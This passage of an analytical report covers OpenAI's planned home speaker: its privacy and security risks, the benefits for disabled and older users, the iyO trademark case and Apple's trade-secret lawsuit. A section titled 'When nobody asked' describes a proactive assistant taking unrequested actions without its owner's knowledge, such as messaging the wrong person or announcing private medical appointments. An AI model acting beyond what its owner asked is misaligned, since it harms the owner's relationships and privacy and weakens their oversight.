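An attacker who took over the speaker or its owner's account could watch the room. This has happened with cameras from Ring, Amazon's home-security company. The FTC alleged in 2023 that attackers had broken into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers and used some of the cameras to harass people in their homes. Ring had also given employees and contractors broad access to private videos. It agreed to pay $5.8 million.

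A sliding lens cover would work even on a hijacked speaker. An indicator light would too, if engineers wired it to the camera's power supply so that software couldn't turn it off while the camera was on. OpenAI will also have to issue security updates for years after the sale. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will normally require at least five years of updates.

### When nobody asked

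MacRumors reported that Altman and Ive have promised an "active participant" that isn't annoying. An assistant that acts on its own initiative may do things without its owner knowing, whereas someone who gets a bad answer to a question at least knows what they asked.

A listening device can mistake private conversation for commands. In 2018, an Amazon Echo sent a recording of a Portland, Oregon couple's private conversation to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said the Echo had misheard a word as "Alexa" and then part of the conversation as a request to send a message. It asked aloud who should receive it, took another fragment for a name in the contact list, asked for confirmation and heard "right". The confirmation step failed because the couple didn't notice the spoken questions, whereas a phone would at least have left a message on its screen.

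OpenAI's models are far better at following a conversation than Alexa was in 2018, but owners would also trust them with more. If the speaker took ten unrequested actions a week and got 99 percent of them right, it would still make about five mistakes a year. Turning on the wrong lamp doesn't matter, but replying to the wrong email might lose the owner a friend or a client, and no later correction would fully undo it.

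The speaker could do serious harm by revealing accurate information to the wrong person. For example, it might announce tomorrow's appointment at a fertility clinic while the owner's mother-in-law is in the kitchen. To avoid this, it would have to identify who is in the room and keep track of what each person already knows, which requires more surveillance.

The obvious safeguard is to let the assistant act alone only when the action is easy to reverse, and to make it ask before it spends money, sends a message or unlocks anything. A daily log on the owner's phone would help the owner catch mistakes that nobody heard. Too many questions would ruin the calm that Altman has promised, but a few a day seem acceptable.

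### The people with most to gain

A talking device with a camera can give some disabled people help they need. Blind people already use Be My Eyes, a phone app that has included OpenAI's models since 2023, to get descriptions of food labels and rooms. A speaker could describe things without the user having to find and aim a phone, though a camera 2.5 centimeters above the counter would miss a lot. People who can't use their hands could control the lights, heating and music by voice and get help with messages. Existing smart speakers do some of this but handle unusual phrasing poorly, and a better model would most help owners who have no easy alternative.

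Older people who live alone could get medicine reminders, conversation and perhaps a call for help after a fall. In 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" among people it had given ElliQ, a talking companion for older adults. The figure comes from users' own reports, so it is hard to know how much of the change ElliQ caused.

Many of these benefits don't require constant recording. A blind cook who wants to know what is in a tin needs the camera for only a few seconds. Detecting a fall requires continuous sensing, but the device could do that locally and send an alert without video. Consent is most difficult for people with dementia, who may benefit greatly from reminders and company but may forget that the speaker has a camera or that it isn't a person. A relative will often have to decide for them.

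## Why can OpenAI not call the device "io"?

OpenAI can't call the device "io" because the startup iyO, whose name sounds the same, persuaded a federal judge to ban the name for AI hardware while a trademark lawsuit is pending. Judge Thompson first imposed the ban in June 2025 and renewed it in April 2026. By then OpenAI had given up the name, so the renewal probably had little effect. In July 2026 the companies reported a settlement in principle, which may since have ended the case, including iyO's claim that Tang Tan obtained its trade secrets.

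### iyO and its audio computer

iyO (legally IYO, Inc.) started inside Google X, the experimental-projects lab of Google's parent company. Jason Rugolo founded it and is its chief executive. Its main product, the iyO One, is the $999 earpiece that Tan and Welinder tried in May 2025. The company calls it an "audio computer" because people use it by talking and listening instead of looking at a screen. In a press release about the lawsuit, IYO (2025) listed answering emails and searching the internet among its uses. Buyers have to book an ear-cleaning appointment, according to product descriptions that OpenAI's lawyers later gave the court.

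The two sides knew each other long before the lawsuit, but they disagree about who was pursuing whom. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reports iyO's claim that Altman and OpenAI had known its brand since at least 2022 because they had discussed working together. Ive and Altman chose the name io in mid-2023, according to court documents described in 9to5Mac's *Sam Altman and Jony Ive lose appeal over ‘io’ name*. If both dates are right, Altman knew of iyO before he and Ive chose a name that sounds just like it.

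According to OpenAI, Rugolo initiated the contact. He had tried to hire Evans Hankey while she was still at Apple, and in early 2025 he asked Altman to fund a project on "the future of human-computer interface". Altman declined because he had a competing project. Rugolo replied "ruh roh" and asked if Altman wanted to work together. OpenAI also says that Rugolo volunteered information and suggested that it buy iyO for $200 million. Altman called the lawsuit "silly" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman fires back at ‘silly’ lawsuit*).

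Rugolo says that Altman, Ive and Tan "investigated" iyO, then tried to eliminate it by copying its name for the io purchase they announced while iyO was raising money. He confronted Altman after the announcement. MacTech (2026) reported that, according to iyO, Altman refused to stop using the name and threatened to sue Rugolo. Both accounts could be largely true, since a founder can push hard for investment from people who are also studying his product.

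### The restraining order of June 2025

iyO sued on June 9, 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the purchase. OpenAI replied that the claims of confusion were "purely hypothetical", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fires Back at IYO’s Bid to Block Use of Io Products* (2025). On June 20 Thompson issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that holds things as they are until a fuller hearing. OpenAI took down the announcement video and removed mentions of io from its website.

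A preliminary injunction forbids an act for as long as a lawsuit runs. The test for it is almost identical to the test for a restraining order. The claimant has to show that:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer harm that a later payment couldn't repair;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favors an order;
4. an order would be in the public interest.

In California's federal courts, a claimant whose case raises only "serious questions" can still get an order if the balance of hardship tips sharply in its favor and it meets the second and fourth requirements. iyO didn't need this easier test because Thompson found that it was likely to win.

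A restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days, but this one was in force for ten months. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, therefore treated it as an injunction and agreed to hear OpenAI's appeal.

In July 2025, iyO asked Thompson to hold the defendants in contempt because OpenAI had posted a new merger announcement. Thompson agreed that the announcement's wording resembled the version OpenAI had taken down, but questioned whether it marketed any products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions at Hearing in ‘io’ Trademark Suit* (2025). She denied the request in September, so OpenAI could evidently still mention that it had bought a company called io.

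### How a famous newcomer can harm a small company

A trademark identifies who makes a product, so the main question in this case is whether people are likely to be confused about that. The two names differ by one letter and sound identical. The overlap would be especially awkward for talking devices, because saying "io" could wake both products if the companies used their names as wake words.

In ordinary trademark confusion, a newcomer picks a name like a famous one and shoppers buy the newcomer's product by mistake. iyO claims reverse confusion, in which the newcomer is the famous company. Someone who reads about Ive's io for months and then sees an advertisement for an iyO earpiece may assume that OpenAI makes it, or that iyO is an imitator, although iyO had the name first. If the io device then gets bad reviews, iyO's reputation suffers too.

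In a reverse-confusion case, the newcomer's fame counts against it. The Ninth Circuit compared how distinctive iyO's name is with how well known io had become, and cited the extensive press coverage of the launch as evidence for iyO. A California software company has since made the same argument, suing OpenAI in October 2026 over the name of its Astra model, according to Law360's *OpenAI's 'Astra' Name Causes 'Reverse Confusion,' Co. Says*.

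### Why iyO didn't have to wait for a sale

OpenAI mainly argued on appeal that iyO had sued too early, because io had not released or advertised a product and would not do so for at least a year. Judge Daniel Bress was skeptical at the hearing in November 2025. "I mean, we've seen the video," he said of the io announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Skeptical About OpenAI’s Bid to Undo ‘io’ Ban* (2025).

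On December 3, Bress and two other Ninth Circuit judges upheld the restraining order. They found that OpenAI had designed the video to build anticipation for io's first product. Because federal trademark law covers advertising as well as sales, the video could itself be an infringing advertisement. Even if it wasn't, the judges considered infringement imminent enough to uphold the order, because io had a working prototype that would compete with iyO's product and planned to sell it under the disputed name.

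The judges also wrote that the video confirmed a plan to release a product in 2026. OpenAI had promised only to share its work that year, but the judges' decision didn't depend on this mistake.

The harm to iyO was also immediate. Its chief executive and investors declared that the io launch had jeopardized its fundraising. The law also helped iyO, because once the owner of a registered trademark shows that it will probably win, the court presumes irreparable harm unless the other side proves otherwise.

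### Why dropping the name was not enough

In February 2026, OpenAI promised not to use the name and offered either to end the restraining order by agreement or to leave it in place and postpone the injunction hearing until 2027. iyO rejected both options, arguing that OpenAI had given no real assurance and that the delay would prolong iyO's trouble finding investors.

On March 10 Thompson refused to postpone the hearing. She thought OpenAI had lacked diligence by waiting more than six months after buying io to request the delay, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning ‘Io’ Name* (2026).

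At the April 14 hearing, Thompson called the proposed delay "a red flag". OpenAI's commitment seemed to last only until January 2027, about a month before the earliest date it might ship the device. iyO's lawyer, Anthony Viola, argued that the defendants had not "walked away from an ability to use a different variation of IYO", according to Mintz's *Judge Questions OpenAI's Position in Ongoing Trademark Dispute*.

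Thompson's suspicion was understandable but somewhat harsh. Welinder's declaration about the name had no end date, and January 2027 was when OpenAI wanted to hold the hearing. Still, OpenAI was free to reverse its decision, and iyO couldn't enforce it.

The law is strict about such promises because a company could otherwise stop when someone sues, get the case dismissed and then start again. A defendant that says it has stopped must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct won't recur. In its April 23 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that OpenAI had not met this standard.

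Part of the reason was a little-known entity called Weynorth Limited. iyO had found eight trademark applications in Weynorth's name, covering computer hardware, for marks that closely resembled iyO's and the one in the io announcement. When iyO's lawyers asked for documents about Weynorth, OpenAI objected without indicating whether it was connected to Weynorth. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI's lawyers said for the first time that the applications had been abandoned four days earlier. Thompson refused to consider this because it came too late under the court's rules.

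None of this proves that Weynorth was acting for OpenAI, since anyone can look up an abandoned application in the trademark register. But companies often use obscure entities to keep product names secret, and if OpenAI had no link to Weynorth, it could easily have told the court so.

### The injunction of April 23, 2026

To judge the likelihood of confusion, Thompson went through eight factors that the Ninth Circuit set out in a 1979 case about boats.

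| Factor | Main consideration | Which side it favored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of the names | iyO's is distinctive, and publicity had made io well known | iyO |
| Relatedness of the products | Both companies describe a replacement for traditional computers | iyO |
| Care that buyers take | Buyers of a $999 earpiece may be careful, but iyO says it is "for everybody" | Neither |
| Similarity of the names | One letter apart and identical in sound | iyO |
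| Sales channels | Both companies use the internet, like nearly everyone else | iyO, slightly |
| Actual confusion | iyO's consumer survey | iyO, slightly |
| Intent | The defendants knew of iyO when they announced io | iyO |
| Expansion into the other's market | Unimportant if the products are already related | Neither |

In the survey, iyO's expert, Mark Keegan, found that 62.3 percent of respondents were confused, but only 24 percent after subtracting the result for a control group. About 38 percent of the control group also gave "confused" answers, so the survey is weaker evidence than the 62.3 percent figure suggests. iyO argued that even 24 percent was well above the usual threshold of 15 percent.

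OpenAI objected that Keegan hadn't shown respondents OpenAI's name or logo, and that more than 35 percent of them had household incomes under $50,000, which makes them unlikely buyers of a $999 earpiece. The income objection is reasonable. The objection about the name and logo is less convincing in a reverse-confusion case, because putting OpenAI's name beside "io" could make people more likely to connect iyO with OpenAI. OpenAI didn't run a survey of its own.

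While the injunction is in force, OpenAI can't use "io", or anything confusingly similar, to market or sell AI hardware like iyO's. OpenAI can still design, build and sell the same speaker under another name.

The Ninth Circuit read the earlier restraining order as covering only products sufficiently similar to iyO's audio computer. Using the name "io" for a screenless speaker for talking to ChatGPT would be risky, because a court could find the two products similar enough.

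Thompson reasoned that an injunction would do OpenAI little harm if the company didn't intend to use the name. She didn't make iyO post a bond, the usual protection for a defendant if an injunction turns out to be wrong, because OpenAI hadn't asked for one. OpenAI lost the publicity it had built around io, but changing the name was fairly cheap because the company had not yet made any packaging.

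### The trade-secret claims

On March 13, 2026, iyO added claims that the defendants had taken its trade secrets, meaning valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep from the public. These claims could harm OpenAI much more than losing the name would. iyO also added Tan and another OpenAI company as defendants.

According to MacTech's summary of the complaint, Tan ordered an iyO One in May 2024, 11 days after iyO's TED talk came out. Nine days later he contacted Dan Sargent, who led design and manufacturing at iyO, to arrange a dinner in early June. iyO says that in the days before the dinner, Sargent downloaded 33 secret files and exported 17 computer-aided design files to formats iyO didn't use, doing the exports outside business hours and giving the files meaningless names. iyO says Sargent has admitted bringing prototypes to show Tan.

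The computer records, if accurate, raise serious questions about what Sargent did with the files, but they don't show whether Tan received them or io used them. iyO would also have to connect its secrets to something OpenAI built, which looks harder if the first product is a kitchen speaker rather than an earpiece. Emails and design files might settle both points, but the two sides were still fighting over documents in April, when another judge, Peter Kang, ordered their lawyers to meet about the dispute.

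iyO wants damages, the defendants' profits from any wrongdoing and a share of the io purchase price, to the extent that io's value came from iyO's property. Each percent of that $6.5 billion would be worth $65 million. The $200 million that Rugolo reportedly wanted for the whole of iyO is about 3 percent.

iyO had already sued Sargent separately in a California state court in July 2025, accusing him of breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets over his meetings with Tan, Fortune (2025) reported. Sargent asked the court to dismiss that case under a California law against lawsuits that punish protected speech, according to Daily Journal's *Engineer backed by Altman and Ive fights iyO trade secrets suit* (2025). It is unclear how the court ruled.

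In the federal case, OpenAI asked Thompson to strike or dismiss iyO's amended complaint. She planned to hear the request on July 28, 2026, but on July 27 the two sides reported a settlement in principle and asked for a seven-day pause. 9to5Mac's *iyO’s trademark lawsuit against OpenAI and Jony Ive paused over settlement talks* (2026) reproduced Thompson's order, which gave them until August 6 to request a dismissal or report on their progress. If the settlement failed, she would hear OpenAI's request on September 8, along with its motion to alter or dissolve the injunction.

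### What was still undecided in December 2026

By early December, there appeared to be no public report of a dismissal, the settlement terms or a ruling from the September hearing. There is perhaps an 85 percent chance that the case has ended, because the companies had already agreed in principle, OpenAI no longer wanted the name, and the trade press, which had covered the dispute closely, would probably have reported a renewed fight.

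A dismissal would also end the preliminary injunction. The settlement would then determine whether OpenAI could ever use "io". It might forbid the name permanently or let OpenAI buy it, though a purchase seems unlikely because OpenAI had told the court that it had adopted a different name.

If the settlement fell through, most of the case is still undecided. This kind of injunction rests on a prediction about who will win, so a jury could still decide that the name io doesn't infringe iyO's trademark. The trade-secret claims would also need a ruling. 9to5Mac reported that the schedule set before the settlement talks had the remaining stages, including a jury trial, running through 2027 and 2028. It also required the two sides to file a joint statement by December 10, 2026, a week before a conference with Thompson. If they file one, the settlement has probably not gone through.

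## Could Apple's trade-secret lawsuit stop the device?

Apple's lawsuit probably won't stop the device. In October 2026 Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's confidential information, but such an order would block the speaker only if OpenAI had built that information into it. The public evidence that it did is thin, though the evidence against one engineer is serious. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that OpenAI will have to change a part, such as the finish on the metal case, and about a 3 percent chance that a court will block sales before the launch.

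### What Apple alleges

Apple filed *Apple v. Liu* (5:26-cv-07078) in the federal court for the Northern District of California on July 10, 2026. The defendants are Chang Liu, an engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January; Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief; io; and two OpenAI entities, the nonprofit foundation and the company it oversees. Apple is suing all five under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and also accuses Liu and Tan of breaking their confidentiality agreements. It did not sue Jony Ive (Fortune, 2026).

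The most detailed allegations concern Liu, who had worked on iPhone electrical systems for eight years. According to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), he kept an Apple laptop when he left and discovered in February that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage. He told Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a colleague still at Apple, that this was "so funny". Over several weeks, he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards. Apple says Liu also coached Peng on how to copy files without attracting the security team's attention and what to study for her OpenAI interview. She joined OpenAI in April.

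Apple accuses Tan of using its internal codenames to ask job candidates about unreleased products. He allegedly told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "Actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell", which surprised at least one of them. Apple also says Tan and his colleagues gave new hires an internal document on how Apple handles departures, so the hires knew what security checks to expect.

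The allegation about metal finishing has the clearest connection to the speaker. Apple says one of its industrial-design partners carried out a secret, multi-step finishing process for OpenAI after OpenAI or its associates misled the partner into thinking Apple had agreed. The complaint doesn't identify the partner, the finish, or the purpose of the finished pieces. Bloomberg has reported that the speaker will have a high-quality metal casing, so a connection is plausible. Apple also says OpenAI approached a supplier that works on power and batteries and asked questions that only Apple insiders would know to ask.

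Apple lists five kinds of secrets:

- hardware designs, including unreleased products and their schedules;
- manufacturing methods, custom machinery, metal alloys and finishes;
- components such as batteries, power chips and displays;
- test results, including records of approaches that failed;
- supply-chain information, such as contracts and the identities of specialized suppliers.

That covers most of what a hardware company does, but Apple describes only a few items specifically, mainly the circuit-board presentation and the finishing process.

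### What counts as a trade secret?

To win under the federal law, Apple has to prove that:

1. it owned information that was valuable because others didn't know it and couldn't easily work it out, and that it took reasonable steps to protect;
2. a defendant acquired the information by improper means, or used or disclosed it without permission, and knew or should have known that this was wrong;
3. this harmed Apple or threatened to.

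Improper means include theft, deception and breaking a duty of secrecy. Buying a product and taking it apart to see how it works is legal, and so is inventing the same thing independently.

Taking a trade secret can be enough to break the law, so Liu's alleged downloads could make him liable even if nothing in the files reached OpenAI's designs. But to interfere with the speaker's release, Apple would have to connect a specific secret to a part of the device.

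Employees are free to take their general skill and experience to a competitor. An engineer who has spent ten years finishing aluminum can tell her new employer that a dirty surface will take dye unevenly. But she can't pass on the exact chemicals, temperatures and times that Apple developed in secret, even if she memorized them and took no documents.

Knowledge of what doesn't work is harder to classify. Apple claims this "negative know-how" as a secret, and it could save a competitor months of failed experiments. But an engineer who has seen a method fail can hardly forget that failure when she plans her next experiment.

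California voids almost all agreements not to work for a competitor, and its courts reject the theory that someone in a similar job will inevitably use an old employer's secrets. Federal trade-secret law forbids judges to block a person from taking a job, and any conditions they set must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. Apple therefore can't force Tan out of OpenAI just because he knows how to build an iPhone.

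A job interviewer can easily go from testing a candidate's skill to seeking a trade secret, for example by asking which battery supplier Apple has picked for next year's watch instead of how the candidate would choose one. Requests for parts raise a similar problem. Anyone can buy an iPhone and remove its battery, but a battery from an unreleased phone could reveal a lot. Most of the requests Apple quotes mention only types of parts, such as batteries and shields, and don't specify whether they came from products already on sale. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said there was reason to think that at least some of the alleged conduct was legal, according to a summary of the San Francisco Examiner's *OpenAI preps for what could be another bitter battle* (2026).

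### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple wants to stop employees from leaving for a competitor. It argues that Apple is presenting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation", Claims Journal reported. The alleged motive is believable, since Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, and suing an engineer by name will discourage others from leaving. But Apple could have that motive and still be right about the files.

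OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. OpenAI also published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help after he left. In late January, a colleague was still copying files from Liu's iCloud account with his permission. In February and March, Apple staff asked Liu technical questions, and he told them whom to ask or where to look. One person in the conversation called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave.

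These messages help Liu because they suggest his former colleagues were careless about the same boundary Apple accuses him of crossing, and they give an innocent reason for some of his contact with Apple's information. OpenAI adds that former Apple employees often keep access they don't want because Apple fails to shut it off. That might explain how Liu could open the network storage, but not why he would download dozens of files from it.

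The companies also disagree about a warning letter that Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, sent OpenAI in February. Apple said in its complaint that OpenAI never responded. The published emails show that Gross wrote to Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, and then mistakenly thanked him for a phone call that was actually with a former Apple employee named Wang. Chang complained to Apple that evening that Gross was lying about the call. So OpenAI did respond, but the emails include no reply to the substance of the letter.

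OpenAI's use of the emails is also questionable. It says Apple told it that Apple was "resolving any issues", which sounds as if the whole matter was under control, but in Gross's email the phrase refers to Wang's offer to cooperate.

OpenAI's objection that Apple is making "vague accusations about other former employees" is more persuasive. The five kinds of secrets are so broad that OpenAI would have trouble telling from them what its engineers must avoid. But vagueness probably won't end the case. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2025 that federal law doesn't require a company to describe its secrets precisely before the two sides exchange evidence, although it must do so eventually. Apple has also given the defendants a preliminary list.

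OpenAI also says it is developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era" and doesn't need Apple's secrets. Its doughnut-shaped speaker is very different from an iPhone, but both need circuit boards, batteries and a well-finished case, so Apple's methods could still be useful to OpenAI. The two companies will also be competing in the home, since Apple introduced a $299 smart home display, the HomeView, in the fall of 2026.

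### The case from August to December

On August 3, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction to bar OpenAI, Liu and Tan from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing the disputed information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Apple also wanted to stop OpenAI from soliciting such information.

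Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple said it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level". That could include someone who forgot to delete an old email. Together with Liu and Tan, the 11 make up about 3 percent of the former Apple employees at OpenAI, though thirteen people would still be a lot if most of them worked on the speaker.

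The best public evidence that anyone used a secret concerns Liu. Apple alleges that in March he simulated an Apple circuit in LTspice, an electrical engineering program, according to 9to5Mac. In messages from around that time, he said that his AI "agent" had learned to run LTspice and review the results. Apple argues that an AI that learns from a secret could keep spreading it, and that the spread could not be undone.

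That fear is reasonable if OpenAI trains a model on the file. If an agent only reads the file to complete a task, the model doesn't change, though a copy may remain in the agent's notes or logs. The defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used an allegedly secret file with any AI platform. Even if he did simulate the circuit, that doesn't show that the speaker contains it.

On October 13, Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some evidence early. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), the defendants had five days to hand over anything they had already collected for the case, such as copies of employees' devices, and 14 days for the rest. The order also covered materials for interviewing Apple candidates and this year's messages between Liu and Peng on the LINE app. Davila let Apple's lawyers question Liu, Tan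 and Peng under oath. He agreed with Apple that digital evidence such as logs might disappear.

But Davila refused Apple early access to all of OpenAI's research files on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He postponed requests involving "Apple Originated Information", a term he called "amorphous as currently defined". He also found OpenAI's objection that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous".

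His refusal to release the research files probably matters more to the launch than anything he granted. Those files are the most likely place for Apple to find proof that the speaker contains its secrets. Without them, Apple will have a hard time justifying an order against the product itself before OpenAI starts selling it.

At a hearing the next day, Davila made his "highly likely" remark about the injunction. He was less receptive to a forensic inspection of every device and file store containing Apple's secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that the inspection would cover only a small number of employees, not 400.

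By then OpenAI had voluntarily agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). It also agreed to collect forensic images, or exact copies, of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*). If OpenAI's denials are true, the promise barely restricts it. Judge Davila may still want an injunction, because he could punish a violation as contempt of court. In the iyO case, another judge in the same district refused to rely on OpenAI's promise to drop the name "io".

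Hours before the hearing, OpenAI accused a former employee, who had come from Apple and later went back, of sending "over a hundred highly confidential files" about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. The files included images of hardware, manufacturing data and supplier information. OpenAI also said this person had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. It asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Apple said it had found no evidence for the claim and accused OpenAI of trying to distract from the evidence against its own staff.

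The timing was convenient for OpenAI, but if the presentation took place, it would be worse than files kept in a personal account, because the information would have reached Apple's leadership. The accusation also makes it harder for OpenAI to play down similar conduct by people who left Apple. Both companies now have something to lose at a trial, which makes a settlement more likely. They were also still partners in bringing ChatGPT to Apple products, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026), so they have a business relationship to protect.

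In late October, Davila ordered OpenAI to provide more information about its recruiting and its employees' devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). The next day, AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026) reported that the trial would not begin until July 2027.

By early December there appeared to be no public report of a ruling on the injunction. It is unclear whether Davila had decided OpenAI's August motion to dismiss the case. A judge can set a trial schedule while such a motion is pending, so the July 2027 date does not mean the motion had been decided. If everyone kept to the October timetable, Apple's lawyers had questioned Liu, Tan and Peng by about the end of November, so Apple may know much more than it did at the hearing.

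### What could a court do to the launch?

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that an injunction could restrict OpenAI's use of certain information, manufacturing processes, suppliers or former Apple employees' work. It could force OpenAI to pause, rework or abandon parts of its hardware program. These outcomes vary widely in likelihood and harm. The chances below are rough estimates for the period before the speaker goes on sale, and the outcomes overlap.

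| Outcome | What Apple would need to show | Effect on the launch | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An order or binding agreement not to use specified information | Former employees probably took secrets and might use them | Little or no delay | About 85% |
| A redesign of one or more parts | A specific secret is in a specific part | From no delay to about six months | About 20% |
| A ban on selling the speaker | Secrets run through the product and OpenAI can't readily remove them | No launch until a redesign, an appeal or a settlement | About 3% |

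Davila seemed ready to grant **an order against using specified information**. OpenAI would have to lock away the files, search for copies and perhaps move a few engineers to other work. Keeping Liu away from circuit design would hardly affect a team of more than 400. Limiting Tan's dealings with suppliers would hurt more, because he runs the hardware group.

The best precedent is a 2017 case in the same federal district, in which the self-driving car company Waymo accused Uber of benefiting from more than 14,000 files that an engineer had downloaded before leaving Waymo. The judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep the engineer away from work on lidar, the laser sensors at issue, but let the rest of Uber's self-driving program continue. The companies settled during the trial in 2018, and Waymo received Uber shares worth about $245 million.

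If OpenAI had to redesign the device, the metal finish would be the part most likely to change. OpenAI could choose another process or supplier, test samples for color and wear, and keep the rest of the speaker. That might take one to three months, and OpenAI could do much of the work between the unveiling and the start of sales. A new circuit board would take longer, perhaps four to six months, because engineers would have to build and test prototypes, and the radios might need new approval.

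The 20 percent estimate includes changes OpenAI might make without a court order, which the public might never hear about. If its lawyers found that the speaker relied on an Apple process, replacing that process before the launch would be much cheaper than replacing it after OpenAI had made a million units.

Apple was in a similar position after losing a patent dispute with the medical-technology company Masimo. It kept selling its newest watches in the United States in 2024 by disabling their blood-oxygen feature. OpenAI couldn't remove a speaker's case or circuit board so easily, but it could replace them.

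In its complaint, Apple asks the court to stop the defendants from possessing, using or disclosing its secrets, but it doesn't specifically ask for a ban on sales of the speaker. An order against using a secret could still block sales if the secret were in every unit, but only until OpenAI replaced the part. OpenAI would appeal, but a ruling might not come in time for a planned launch. In the iyO case, the Ninth Circuit took more than five months to rule on the order against the name.

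Apple could also ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports of the speaker, which OpenAI reportedly may make in Vietnam. The commission can block products made with stolen trade secrets, but its cases usually take well over a year. A case that began in January 2027 would probably not end until the middle of 2028.

The trial schedule also favors a launch. OpenAI has said it won't ship the speaker before the end of February 2027, about four months before the trial is due to start in July. If sales begin in that period, Apple will have to seek damages for them or try to stop a product that people are already buying.

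OpenAI could probably afford the damages. If it sold ten million speakers at $300 each and a court awarded Apple 5 percent of the $3 billion in sales, Apple would receive $150 million. For willful and malicious theft, a judge could add up to twice that amount, bringing the total to as much as $450 million, less than 1 percent of OpenAI's current annual revenue. Apple could ask for more by arguing that the secrets had saved OpenAI years of research.

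The lawsuit may delay the speaker more by making suppliers cautious than through any court order. Apple says Foxconn, Luxshare and Goertek, which all work for Apple, have also taken on work for OpenAI. A supplier that earns billions from Apple might refuse an unusual OpenAI request, or ask for written proof that the method isn't Apple's, even when the request is legal. Each check might take only a week or two, but OpenAI has never mass-produced a consumer device and needs these companies' help to do it.
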